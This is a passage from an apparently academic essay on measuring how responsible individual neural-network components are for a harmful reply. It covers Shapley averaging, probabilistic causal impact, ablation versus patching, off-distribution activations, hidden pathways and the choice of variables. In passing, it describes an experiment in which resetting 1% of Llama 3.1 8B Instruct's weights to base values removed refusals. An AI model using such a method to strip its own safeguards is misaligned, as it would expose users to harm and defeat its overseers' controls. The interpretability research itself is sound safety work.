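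A ranking that preserved the original preference at every circuit size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 therefore means that the selected parts often favour the answer much more strongly than the intact network does, presumably because the ranking leaves out parts that oppose the answer. This is good evidence that the method finds components that promote an answer, but weaker evidence of how much each one mattered when the opposing parts were also active. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the preference has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate the score, so they add a second measure that gives small circuits more weight.

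They also applied the method to weights, using a judge to score whether the model had refused. Because they trained the ranking with reinforcement learning, they didn't need a gradient for the judge. Resetting 1% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values in the base model was enough to remove refusals while preserving the model's capabilities. This suggests that a similar ranking could use a judge's scores for harm, although the experiment tested refusals in general, not the cause of any particular reply.

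### Averaging with some variables frozen

Averaging alone doesn't solve preemption. If Suzy's and Billy's throws are the components and the broken bottle is the outcome, each throw has a Shapley value of 1/2, even though only Suzy's rock hit the bottle. Halpern's modified definition distinguishes the two throws by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. Urbaniak and colleagues' probabilistic causal impact (PCI) method keeps this step but averages over many choices of what to hold fixed.

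The main example is a bank that checks the credit of men only and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Changing only her gender wouldn't help, because she would then fail the credit check. Changing only her credit wouldn't help either, because the bank would never look at it. But if the investigator holds fixed the fact that she didn't fail a check, changing her gender gets her the loan. No choice of variables to hold fixed makes her credit matter in the same way.

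To estimate a score, PCI repeatedly draws a set of suspects, a set of other variables to freeze at their actual values, and alternative values for the suspects. It then runs the model twice with the same random noise. In one run the suspects keep their actual values, and in the other they take the alternatives. If y\* is the actual outcome, and Yˢ and Yⁿ are the outcomes of the first and second runs, the score for a yes-or-no outcome is

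$$\mathrm{PCI}(X) = \Pr\big(X \text{ is among the suspects},\; Y^s = y^*,\; Y^n \neq y^*\big).$$

Other versions of the score measure how far a continuous outcome moves. Urbaniak and colleagues also consider a less strict bank, which checks 20% of women and 90% of men and makes occasional exceptions. Without freezing, Alice's credit scores 0.240 and her gender 0.210. When the method can freeze whether she failed a check, her gender scores 0.263 and her credit 0.199. Urbaniak and colleagues think gender should rank above credit, as it does here.

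The scores also provably correspond to actual causation. On a single run with fixed noise, a set of suspects gets a positive score exactly when changing it, with some choice of variables frozen, would change the outcome. Discarding every positive-scoring set that contains a smaller one leaves exactly the actual causes under Halpern's modified definition. The size of a positive score doesn't indicate the degree of responsibility. The guarantee also doesn't cover picking the highest-scoring set after averaging over noise, which can miss an actual cause.

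The proof assumes that every permitted choice of suspects and frozen variables has some chance of selection, that every alternative value is possible, and that no suspect is completely determined by the others. A list of suspects that covered a whole transformer would break the last assumption, because the token embeddings and earlier components together determine every later component. Heads in a single layer would usually satisfy it, and later components could then be frozen.

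To test how PCI scales, Urbaniak and colleagues joined many copies of the Suzy and Billy example. An exact search hit its one-hour limit at 17 variables. Sampling, which tried at most a few hundred combinations at each size, reached 73 to 145 variables, depending on the number of samples. It identified the right thrower more than 85% of the time up to about 60 variables according to the paper's overview, or up to 73 to 89 according to its detailed results. Random guessing would be right half the time, because each bottle had only two possible throwers. With the same number of samples, accuracy averaged 94% with freezing and 86% without it.

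The test had 145 variables, the same number as GPT-2 small's 144 heads plus one verdict, but it was easier than a test on a transformer would be because the bottles were independent of one another and freezing extra variables never hid a cause. In a transformer, freezing one head too many could block the path under investigation. If only one choice of frozen variables reveals a cause, sampling can take as long as an exhaustive search.

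Urbaniak and colleagues also ran PCI on a commercial property-valuation model trained on millions of data points. Nobody knows the correct attributions for that model, so the result shows only that the calculation is feasible.

Even an irrelevant variable can have a positive score, because PCI sometimes changes it together with a real cause. In one test, Urbaniak and colleagues corrected for this by including a variable unconnected to the outcome and subtracting its score from the other variables' scores. An investigator could do the same with a component known to be inactive, or change only one suspected component at a time.

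### What an average can hide

Defenders of Chockler and Halpern's measure can reply that averaging discards the information the measure was designed to provide, namely how close a component was to being decisive. In Heimersheim and Nanda's circuits, A and B each have a responsibility of 1 when the output needs both of them and 1/2 when it needs only one. Disabling A alone stops the output only in the first case, yet A's Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases, as is B's.

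PCI can also lower the score of a decisive cause. In an example that Urbaniak and colleagues take from Pearl, one enemy poisons a traveller's water and another empties the canteen. Suppose the traveller drinks before the canteen is emptied and dies of the poison. With the right variables frozen, the death depends entirely on the poisoning. But after averaging over other choices, the poisoner scores only 1/3, and the enemy who emptied the canteen scores 5/24. Urbaniak and colleagues defend the second score by saying that this enemy isn't completely blameless. That may be reasonable for a would-be murderer, but it is a poor reason to give a positive score to an attention head that contributed nothing on the run in question.

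In a variation, the poison is fatal only 10% of the time, though it does kill the traveller on this occasion. The poisoner's score falls from 1/3 to 5/24. Urbaniak and colleagues approve of the drop because the poison is less reliable, but they attribute it to the extra variable in the new model, which halves the weight of the most revealing choice of which variables to freeze. A network has thousands of variables to freeze, so a component's score could shrink just because the investigator described the network in more detail.

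The investigator also has to choose a distribution over interventions. Shapley values give equal weight to every number of missing components, so for GPT-2 small, half the tests of a given head would remove at least 72 of the other 143 heads. A head's average influence on such a damaged network may be a poor guide to its role in the actual reply. PCI lets the investigator favour smaller changes, but Urbaniak and colleagues concede that someone without a strong prior view has no principled default. A bad choice can change which variables score highest, and the results won't show that this has happened.

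Chockler-Halpern scores avoid this choice, but they still depend on the replacement values and on which settings the modeller allows. Someone who wants to rank components by their typical influence has good reason to prefer an average. For a single harmful reply, though, changing one head alone could have prevented the harm even if that head's average is only 0.02. The investigator would need the Chockler-Halpern score or a but-for test to find that out.

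## The case that the required counterfactuals are ill-defined

All the methods so far set part of a network to a new value and treat the result as evidence of what would have happened without that part. On a fourth view, this inference often fails, and the scores that depend on it may have no clear meaning.

An investigator with the model's weights can set one attention head's output to zero, rerun the email break-in prompt and find that the model now refuses. This establishes how the edited network behaves, but it shows whether the head caused the original reply only if a zero output amounts to the head not contributing and the rest of the network handles the edit in its usual way. Critics argue that there is often no good reason to believe either. Nothing in the network determines the right replacement value, and the edit may create an off-distribution state, an internal state that the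 network never reaches on natural inputs.

These critics write about ablation and patching in general, so applying their arguments to responsibility scores is an inference, but the scores seem especially vulnerable to them. Under AC2, one alternative value and one contingency are enough to make something a cause, so a thorough search will find a bizarre setting if one works. A score of 1/4 also depends on a run with four altered components, and each alteration could put the network in a state it doesn't normally reach.

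### Ambiguous manipulations

The problem with replacement values is older than language models. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease, without knowing that the total combines LDL, which causes it, and HDL, which prevents it. In their example, a person with a medium total has an 80% risk of heart disease if their LDL is high and their HDL is low, but a 10% risk if their LDL is low and their HDL is high.

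Setting a patient's total cholesterol to medium has no single effect, because the risk depends on how the doctor does it. A randomised trial of one drug would produce a single number, but it would not show that another drug could lower total cholesterol to the same level with the opposite effect on the heart. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. They consider reporting the whole range of possible effects, assigning probabilities to the ways of carrying out the manipulation, or answering "can't tell". They regard a single number without a warning as misleading.

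Ambiguity doesn't always matter. In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 30% risk, so the effect on heart disease is determinate. The same manipulation can still have an indeterminate effect on another disease that depends on HDL alone.

When an investigator describes a counterfactual in words, such as "without this head" or "if the model had recognised the request as harmful", many different activations fit the description, and they may lead to different replies. Setting a neuron to 0 avoids this ambiguity because it specifies the exact variable and value.

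### The four units with other replacement values

In the earlier example, four units determine the harm score s = 3A + 2B + 2C + D, all four are at 1, and the reply is harmful if s is at least 5. When removing a unit meant setting it to 0, every unit had responsibility 1/2. Other replacement values give different results:

| Values that a changed unit may take | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
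| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any real number | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a replacement value of 0.5, changing A lowers the score by 1.5, changing B or C lowers it by 1, and changing D lowers it by 0.5. The score starts at 8 and has to fall by more than 3. Changing A, B and C together lowers it by 3.5, and no smaller set is enough, so each has responsibility 1/3. Changing D never turns a harmful reply into a harmless one. If A and B have already changed, the score is 5.5, and changing D as well brings it to exactly 5, which is still harmful. If A, B and C have all changed, the reply is already harmless.

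Moving the replacement value from 0 to −0.1 doubles A's score, because A alone then brings s down to 4.7. If any real number is allowed, the investigator can set D to −3, which lowers s to 4, and every unit becomes a full cause. Widening the set of permitted values can raise a score but never lower it, because every contingency that worked before still works.

In Chockler and Halpern's definition, a causal model includes a set of possible values for each variable. An investigator can easily list these for a voter or a rock, but a neuron's activation could be almost any number, and some published experiments have multiplied activations by as much as 15. Unless the investigator restricts the values, the formula tends to give a score of 1 to every component with enough influence on the output. If the investigator does restrict them, the scores partly reflect that choice.

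### How the choice matters in real models

In an experiment separate from the two-step questions described earlier, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for their effect when zeroed. Zeroing all 12 cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, whereas zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. The effects of the selected neurons added up almost perfectly and carried over to rephrased questions. On ten new questions, zeroing the same neurons cut the preference by 24%. Most researchers would take these results as good evidence that the neurons matter.

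Yavuz then gave the neurons the activations they had on other capital questions, and the preference hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, typically differing from their average by only 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing them removed a constant signal that the model relied on, and Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about Paris or any other particular answer.

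Fire investigators face a similar choice with oxygen. The house would not have burned without oxygen, but the oxygen was there every other day too. It counts as a cause if the comparison is with a room that has no air, but not if the comparison is with the same room on an ordinary day. Likewise, a neuron like Yavuz's could have a positive responsibility score if its value is replaced with 0, and a score of 0 if its value is replaced with one from another prompt.

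Replacing a component's output with its output on another prompt can also do more damage than setting it to zero. In *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026), GPT-2 small completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". Replacing the output of the first MLP block with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in" dropped "Yahoo" from first place to 95th. Over 500 pairs of factual prompts, the paper's swap-based measure ranked this block first among the model's 24 attention and MLP blocks, while zero ablation ranked it ninth. Further tests suggested that the block carries information about which relation the prompt asks for, such as ownership or location, so the swap would have given later layers the wrong relation instead of only removing the right one.

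Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives the reason in a simplified model whose components add their contributions to a score. If a component contributes c(x) on the prompt x, patching in its value from the prompt x′ changes the score by

$$c(x') - c(x),$$

while ablating the component changes it by −c(x). Patching therefore measures a difference between two prompts, ablation measures a level on one prompt, and neither limits the size of the other.

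Suppose two components each contribute 0.5 on the harmful run and −1 on a harmless prompt, and a reply is harmful if the total is above 0. Zeroing one component leaves a total of 0.5, so both must be zeroed to make the reply harmless, which gives each a responsibility of 1/2. Patching in just one component's value from the harmless prompt brings the total to −0.5, which makes the reply harmless and gives each a responsibility of 1. An investigator who zeroed components one at a time might conclude that the model had a backup, even though neither component changes its contribution when the other is removed.

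The choice of ablation method sometimes makes little difference. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists five methods in use, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two simplest, zero and mean ablation. In five models, including Llama and Mistral, the performance losses under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. However, average activations in the five models were almost exactly zero, so the two methods wrote nearly the same values. Their agreement is therefore little evidence of what would happen with a substantially different replacement value. Arora and colleagues found that gradient-based methods that predicted the effects of patching well were much worse at predicting those of zero ablation, although their own trained rankings predicted both well.

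### A best value to write in

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to remove the arbitrariness by asking how well the model could have performed without the component. They point out that an ablation can do damage in two ways. It deletes the information that the component carried, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a replacement value might make later layers treat the prompt as a different prompt, or as something unlike anything in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they use the constant that disturbs the model least on average:

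$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big],$$

where M(x) is the model's normal output on x, Mₐ(x) is its output with the component fixed at a, and the loss 𝓛 measures how far apart the two outputs are.

Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, using the task about who received an object. For the median component, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. So most of a typical component's apparent importance under the older methods came from the replacement value itself. Li and Janson don't claim to eliminate spoofing, because every available constant may pass some information to the later layers.

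Replacing a unit's value with the constant that best preserves the output is a sensible way to measure importance over many prompts, but it's less suitable for responsibility, because the output here is the harm whose causes the investigator wants to find. If the investigator fits the constant on prompts that all lead to harmful replies, and unit A is at 1 on all of them, the best constant for A is 1, so replacing A changes nothing and A scores 0. Fitting the constant on a wider set of prompts would avoid this, but the investigator would then have to choose the set.

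### States the network never enters

Setting a component to a value it often takes can still put the network in a state that it never reaches naturally. Suppose that the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Copying the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc, even though each neuron's value is natural on its own.

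Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that for nearly every shape of the natural region, copying a neuron's value from one natural state into another can produce a state outside the region. Take any list of values that the neurons have separately on natural inputs. Start with a natural state in which the first neuron has its listed value, copy in the second neuron's value from a natural state that has it, and continue through the list. If no copying step leaves the natural region, the final state is in the region too. Because the list was arbitrary, the region must then contain every combination of values that its neurons take separately. Among convex regions (those without dents or holes), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. For a ball, an ellipsoid or a tilted box, at least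 one swap leaves the region.

The proof shows that such swaps exist, but not how often an investigator would encounter one. Contingencies make them more likely, because each contingency combines altered values for some components with actual values for others.

Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in Llama-based language models for three common methods: adding the average difference in activations between two kinds of prompt, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping subspaces learned by DAS. They measured the earth mover's distance between the altered and natural activations, which is roughly the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Grant and colleagues stress that this alone doesn't make the methods invalid.

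To show how it could mislead, they built a small circuit with four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three hidden units:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
\end{aligned}$$

The circuit outputs class A if the three units add up to more than 0, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural examples. A researcher who wants to turn B into A might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each example of B.

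| State | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second example | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first example | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second example | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first example, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second example, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

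Both patched examples now count as A, as the researcher hoped. But the first does so entirely through u₃, which is inactive on all four natural examples. Someone who looked only at the output would think the patch had reproduced the way the circuit normally recognises A. Grant and colleagues call u₃ a hidden pathway.

Grant and colleagues then moved the patched state to the nearest mixture of the two A examples, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units fell to 0, and the circuit went back to outputting B. They take this as confirmation that the original effect came from the unnatural state. The result is also a reason for caution about mixtures, since the point halfway between two natural examples of A isn't itself natural, and the circuit doesn't classify it as A.

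A patch can also have an effect that appears only later. Grant and colleagues extended the circuit with a context value and a third class, C. With the first patched example, the extended circuit outputs A if the context value is below 0.75 and C if above, although natural states never lead to C at values below 1. An edit that seems safe by itself could therefore alter the responsibility verdict once a contingency changes something else.

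Some divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 has no effect on the result, since W(h + v) = Wh. More generally, a change that never affects the output won't undermine a claim about what the network does from that layer onwards, but it could still undermine a claim about a particular step in between. Grant and colleagues therefore hold that whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made, and they leave open how to tell harmful from harmless divergence in general.

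### How often edits mislead

Earlier evidence came from experiments that corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its key words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared this method with replacing the words with similar ones, such as "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". In a search for the layers of GPT-2 XL that recall facts, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as word replacement did. In GPT-2 small, an attention head that normally helps identify the recipient of an object seemed to hinder the task when noise was used. Zhang and Nanda think noise partly breaks the model's normal mechanisms, though they describe their evidence as tentative.

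Zero ablation raises the same concern. *reward-lens* (2026), the documentation of a software library for studying models that score replies, describes it as off-distribution by construction.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, compared ablating a block, by replacing its output with its average, against a control. The control changed the residual stream by the same amount at the same place, but with the entries of the change shuffled so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. In MambaVision-T, an image classifier, the shuffled changes did almost exactly as much damage as the real ablations. Averaged over the blocks, the difference was between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points of accuracy. This is partly because ablating any one of the model's blocks does little damage. In DeiT-Small, another image classifier,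 a real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than a shuffled one.

A similar control could work for a language model. If zeroing a head stops the harmful reply, but a shuffled change of the same size stops it too, the investigator hasn't shown that the head's content mattered. But Kousar and Zia also found that removing all of MambaVision's blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together, far more than shuffled changes to the same blocks. This partly supports testing components in combination, since the single removals missed most of what these blocks contributed.

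*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) provides the most direct test of hidden pathways. Liu and Chen planted extra pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, and switching them off revealed which interventions had relied on them. DAS readily found the pathways. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on them for three of the four kinds of pathway. Searching for a contingency that reverses a harmful verdict is also optimisation, and it could exploit similar shortcuts.

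On the same task, two standard measures of an edit's distance from natural states did worse than chance at identifying the successes that relied on a planted pathway, so discarding the most distant edits would not have reliably removed those successes. Liu and Chen suggest that small, ordinary-looking changes were enough to trigger the pathways, while genuine successes often needed larger ones.

A test applied further downstream gave better results. It confines every later neuron to the range it shows on natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. The test worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

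In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. But when they barred DAS from using the main directions in activation space, about 30% of its successes at matching verbs to subjects in Qwen2.5-7B seemed to depend on out-of-range activity. The results are reassuring about ordinary patching of one site at a time, but less so about contingencies. Contingencies are most likely to create unnatural combinations, and the check missed at least 97% of the planted cases in which only the combination was unnatural.

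### What the remedies cost

Chockler and Halpern anticipated that some contingencies would be unreasonable, so they let the modeller exclude them by specifying which settings are allowable. The obvious rule for a network, allowing only states that natural inputs produce, would exclude every counterfactual if taken literally, because a network with its prompt and noise fixed has only one natural state, the actual one. The investigator would have to settle for a weaker rule, such as requiring each layer's activations to match those on some natural input.

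Even the weaker rule can give real causes a score of 0. Suppose that the four units are in one layer, that A and B always have the same value on natural inputs, and that C and D do too. To test A, the investigator needs two allowable settings that differ only in A. But if A matches B in one, it can't match B in the other. The same is true of every unit, so all four score 0, although nothing else contributed to the harm. An investigator could recover a cause by treating A and B as a single variable, but would then be scoring the pair rather than either unit.

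The rule also affects preemption. As explained earlier, Suzy's score falls by half if we forbid counterfactuals in which an accurate throw misses. A primary head with an idle backup would lose half its score in the same way. The result is worse under Halpern's modified definition, where the smallest remaining cause is the two throws together, so Billy's throw becomes part of the cause of the shattering.

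A simpler remedy is to use only values that components have on real prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations, and Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting a prompt by replacing words, since the model could plausibly receive the resulting prompt. This avoids arbitrary numbers such as 0 but can still produce unnatural combinations, as the disc example shows. Taking all the replacement values from the same run would make the altered components consistent with one another, though they could still conflict with the unaltered ones.

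The score also becomes relative to the other prompt. It measures how close a component was to being decisive for the harmful reply given what the component does on, say, a request for help recovering one's own email account, rather than how close it was in general. Components that do the same thing on both prompts, like the neurons in Yavuz's capital questions, score zero. Li and Janson note that well-matched prompt pairs are easy to construct for toy tasks but may be difficult or impossible to construct for more general behaviour, which would include most harmful replies.

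Researchers can also train interventions to stay close to natural states. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to distributed alignment search (DAS) based on how far the altered state is from the average of natural states with the intended values. In a language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task, a version that used the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%.

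The penalty needs natural examples with the right combination of values. Grant and colleagues found few of these in the dataset for their language-model experiment, so they generated more. If no natural input realises a contingency, there are no such examples to generate, so the method has no target. Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that reducing the average divergence doesn't guarantee that an edit avoids hidden pathways.

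Liu and Chen apply their penalty to the activity of later layers. Without it, at least 98.5% of DAS successes in GPT-2 depended mainly on planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. The penalty cut that share to under 5% and lowered the overall success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the directions that the model really uses, the penalty made successes rarer, and at least 92% of the remaining ones still depended on planted pathways. The penalty helps an optimiser choose a natural route when there is one, but there may be none when an investigator tests a component that played no real part in the reply.

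Someone who only needs to know the effect of a specific intervention, and not how the network normally works, can avoid much of the difficulty. For example, an engineer who plans to zero a head needs to know whether zeroing it would have stopped this reply. The result is useful even if the network produced it through computations that don't occur in normal operation.

Spirtes and Scheines' advice for ambiguous manipulations seems the most practical for an investigator who does want to explain the original reply. The investigator can compute the score with several defensible replacement values, such as zero, the component's average and its values on various other prompts, and report the full range of scores. If a head scores 1 with all of them, the ambiguity doesn't matter much for that reply. Unit D in the four-unit example scores anywhere from 0 to 1, so the investigator can't tell how responsible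 it is.

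## Whether a network has one right set of parts to count

An investigator who reports a range of scores over several replacement values still assumes a particular list of parts. Chockler and Halpern's formula counts variables, and there is usually more than one way to divide the same network into variables.

Suppose a reply is harmful whenever the combined signal from two neurons, A and B, is above 0, and both are at 1. The reply stays harmful unless both are silenced, so each has responsibility 1/2. An engineer then replaces B with nine identical copies, each with a ninth of B's outgoing weight. The network's output stays the same on every prompt, but now all nine copies must be silenced before the reply depends on A, so A's responsibility drops to 1/10. Averaging A's contribution with the Shapley value doesn't help, because that value also drops from 1/2 to 1/10.

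Merging or rotating variables can instead raise a score, as when the sum of two redundant neurons scored 1 although each neuron scored 1/2. Chockler and Halpern's weights could restore A's score, but only if the investigator knew that the nine copies had once been a single neuron.

Scores of 1 often depend less on the choice of parts. If changing A alone makes the reply harmless, A scores 1 however the investigator splits or merges the other parts, because none of them has to change. The choice therefore matters most for scores below 1 and for defining the candidate itself.

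### Causal claims relative to a model

Halpern thinks nobody should expect a unique set of variables. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue that the choice of variables is partly subjective, although once the modeller has chosen them, the world determines the equations that connect them. After a car crash, a traffic engineer may cite the design of the road and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up, and a suitable choice of variables can accommodate either answer. Halpern and Pearl add in *Causes and Explanations* that which contingencies to take seriously also depends partly on the model's purpose.

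Halpern and Hitchcock limit the choice of variables by requiring that the values of different variables not be logically related. For example, if one variable records whether Martha says "hello" and another whether she says it loudly, no intervention can make her say it loudly without saying it. Under the same rule, an investigator can't include two neurons and their sum as three variables in one model, since nobody can set both neurons to 0 and the sum to 2. At any one place in a network, the investigator has to choose between the neurons and the features built from them.

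They also suggest a test of stability. If a causal verdict keeps reversing as the modeller adds variables, a lawyer would have good grounds to object to any one model in the series. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) proves that such reversals can continue forever. For example, a model might start with two unrelated variables, A and B, both at 1. The modeller then adds a variable X, also at 1, and lets B become 0 only if A and X are both 0. As long as X stays at 1, A and B behave as before. Yet A is now a cause of B's value, because B depends on A under the contingency that X is 0. Adding another variable can cancel this effect and adding a further one can restore it, so A's responsibility alternates between 0 and 1/2.

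Halpern doesn't consider this a problem in practice, because the added variables matter only in highly abnormal circumstances. He proves that adding variables can't turn a single non-cause into a cause, provided that no state in which an added variable departs from its equation counts as at least as normal as what happened. He admits that this is a strong assumption, and it would be stronger still in a network. An investigator who added MLP neurons to a model of the attention heads could alter the heads in a contingency, but could not set any new neuron to a value other than the one its equation gave. This would rule out most of the contingencies that the neurons make possible.

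### Many explanations for one small network

Experiments do not always single out one choice of variables. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible sub-network with the rest of the network removed, and 85 reproduced the behaviour perfectly. For each of these 85, they found on average 535.8 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR.

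They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that responded to interchange interventions exactly as the algorithms' variables did. They found 159 perfect mappings, with at least one for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

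Only some of these counts are a problem for responsibility scores. If the variables are neurons and the replacement value is fixed, each neuron has exactly one score on a given input, however many circuits can perform the task alone. Having several such circuits is a form of redundancy, which the score is supposed to reflect. The 159 mappings are more troubling if the goal is to score concepts, because the evidence doesn't determine which neurons hold a concept or even which concepts the network uses. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may not carry over from toy networks to large language models, but argue that someone would need to show why it disappears.

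### Maps that can fit any algorithm

More flexible ways of matching activations to concepts make the problem worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can pass as an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
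- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption explains much of the result. If every input produces distinct activations in every layer, a complicated enough map can identify the input from those activations, compute the algorithm's output for it, and select activations that produce that output. The investigator then credits the network with computation that the map performs.

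Sutter and colleagues tested such maps on Pythia language models, using the task of identifying who received an object. A non-linear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. It could also align the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task. If accuracy were the only requirement, an investigator could therefore find a variable called "recognised the request as harmful" in an untrained network and give that variable a responsibility score.

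Two results make this problem less severe. The maps failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from training, so a demanding test on new material can rule out some of them. In a model with 410 million parameters, linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model itself improved during training, whereas the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

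### Features that depend on the size of the dictionary

Sparse autoencoders don't require the researcher to propose an algorithm, but the researcher still chooses how many features the autoencoder may use. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether this number matters. They inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and found that some were new to it, so the smaller autoencoder's list of features was incomplete. They also trained one autoencoder on the directions that another had learned, and found that features from large autoencoders often broke down into combinations of features from smaller ones, so the larger lists didn't consist of indivisible units.

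Suppose a small autoencoder has one feature for "illegal access", and removing it makes the model refuse to help with the email break-in. That feature scores 1. A larger autoencoder might have separate features for "stolen passwords" and "unauthorised logins", both active on this prompt and either of which is enough to produce the reply. Each would then score 1/2, though the model and the prompt are the same.

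Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that this sort of splitting is a problem only if there must be one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without treating one level as the real one, and choose between levels according to what they want to explain or control. This is a good defence of using several sets of features, but it doesn't help someone who must put a single number in an incident report, because scores of 1 and 1/2 would both be correct, each for its own list of features.

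### The dispute over dormant directions

Linear maps can also lead to disagreement about what counts as a part. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a patch to a subspace can produce the expected output by activating a direction that the network normally leaves dormant. Their simplest example has three hidden neurons. An input x gives them the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

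$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

Only the third neuron carries the signal. The first varies with the input but can't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but always stays at 0.

If we run the network with input 1 and patch in the sum of the first two neurons from a run with input 5, their sum becomes 5 while their difference stays at 1. The hidden values are then (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, the same as for an unpatched run with input 5. Neither patched neuron normally affects the output, but the patch uses the variation in the first neuron to activate the second.

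Responsibility scores are ambiguous too, because they depend on which variables the investigator chooses. Suppose an output of 3 or more counts as harmful, the actual input is 5, and replacement values come from a run with input 1. If the neurons are the variables, the third scores 1 and the others score 0. If the investigator instead describes the first two neurons by their sum and difference, the sum also scores 1, which makes it a full cause even though each of the two neurons scored 0.

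Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in one MLP block that seemed to record the order of two names. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the portion of the direction that can't reach the block's output, the reduction was only 13.5%, and patching the whole block slightly strengthened the preference. Patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and the two comparable checks gave similar reductions of 127.5% and 123.6%. They conclude that subspace patching can work, but a successful patch needs further evidence.

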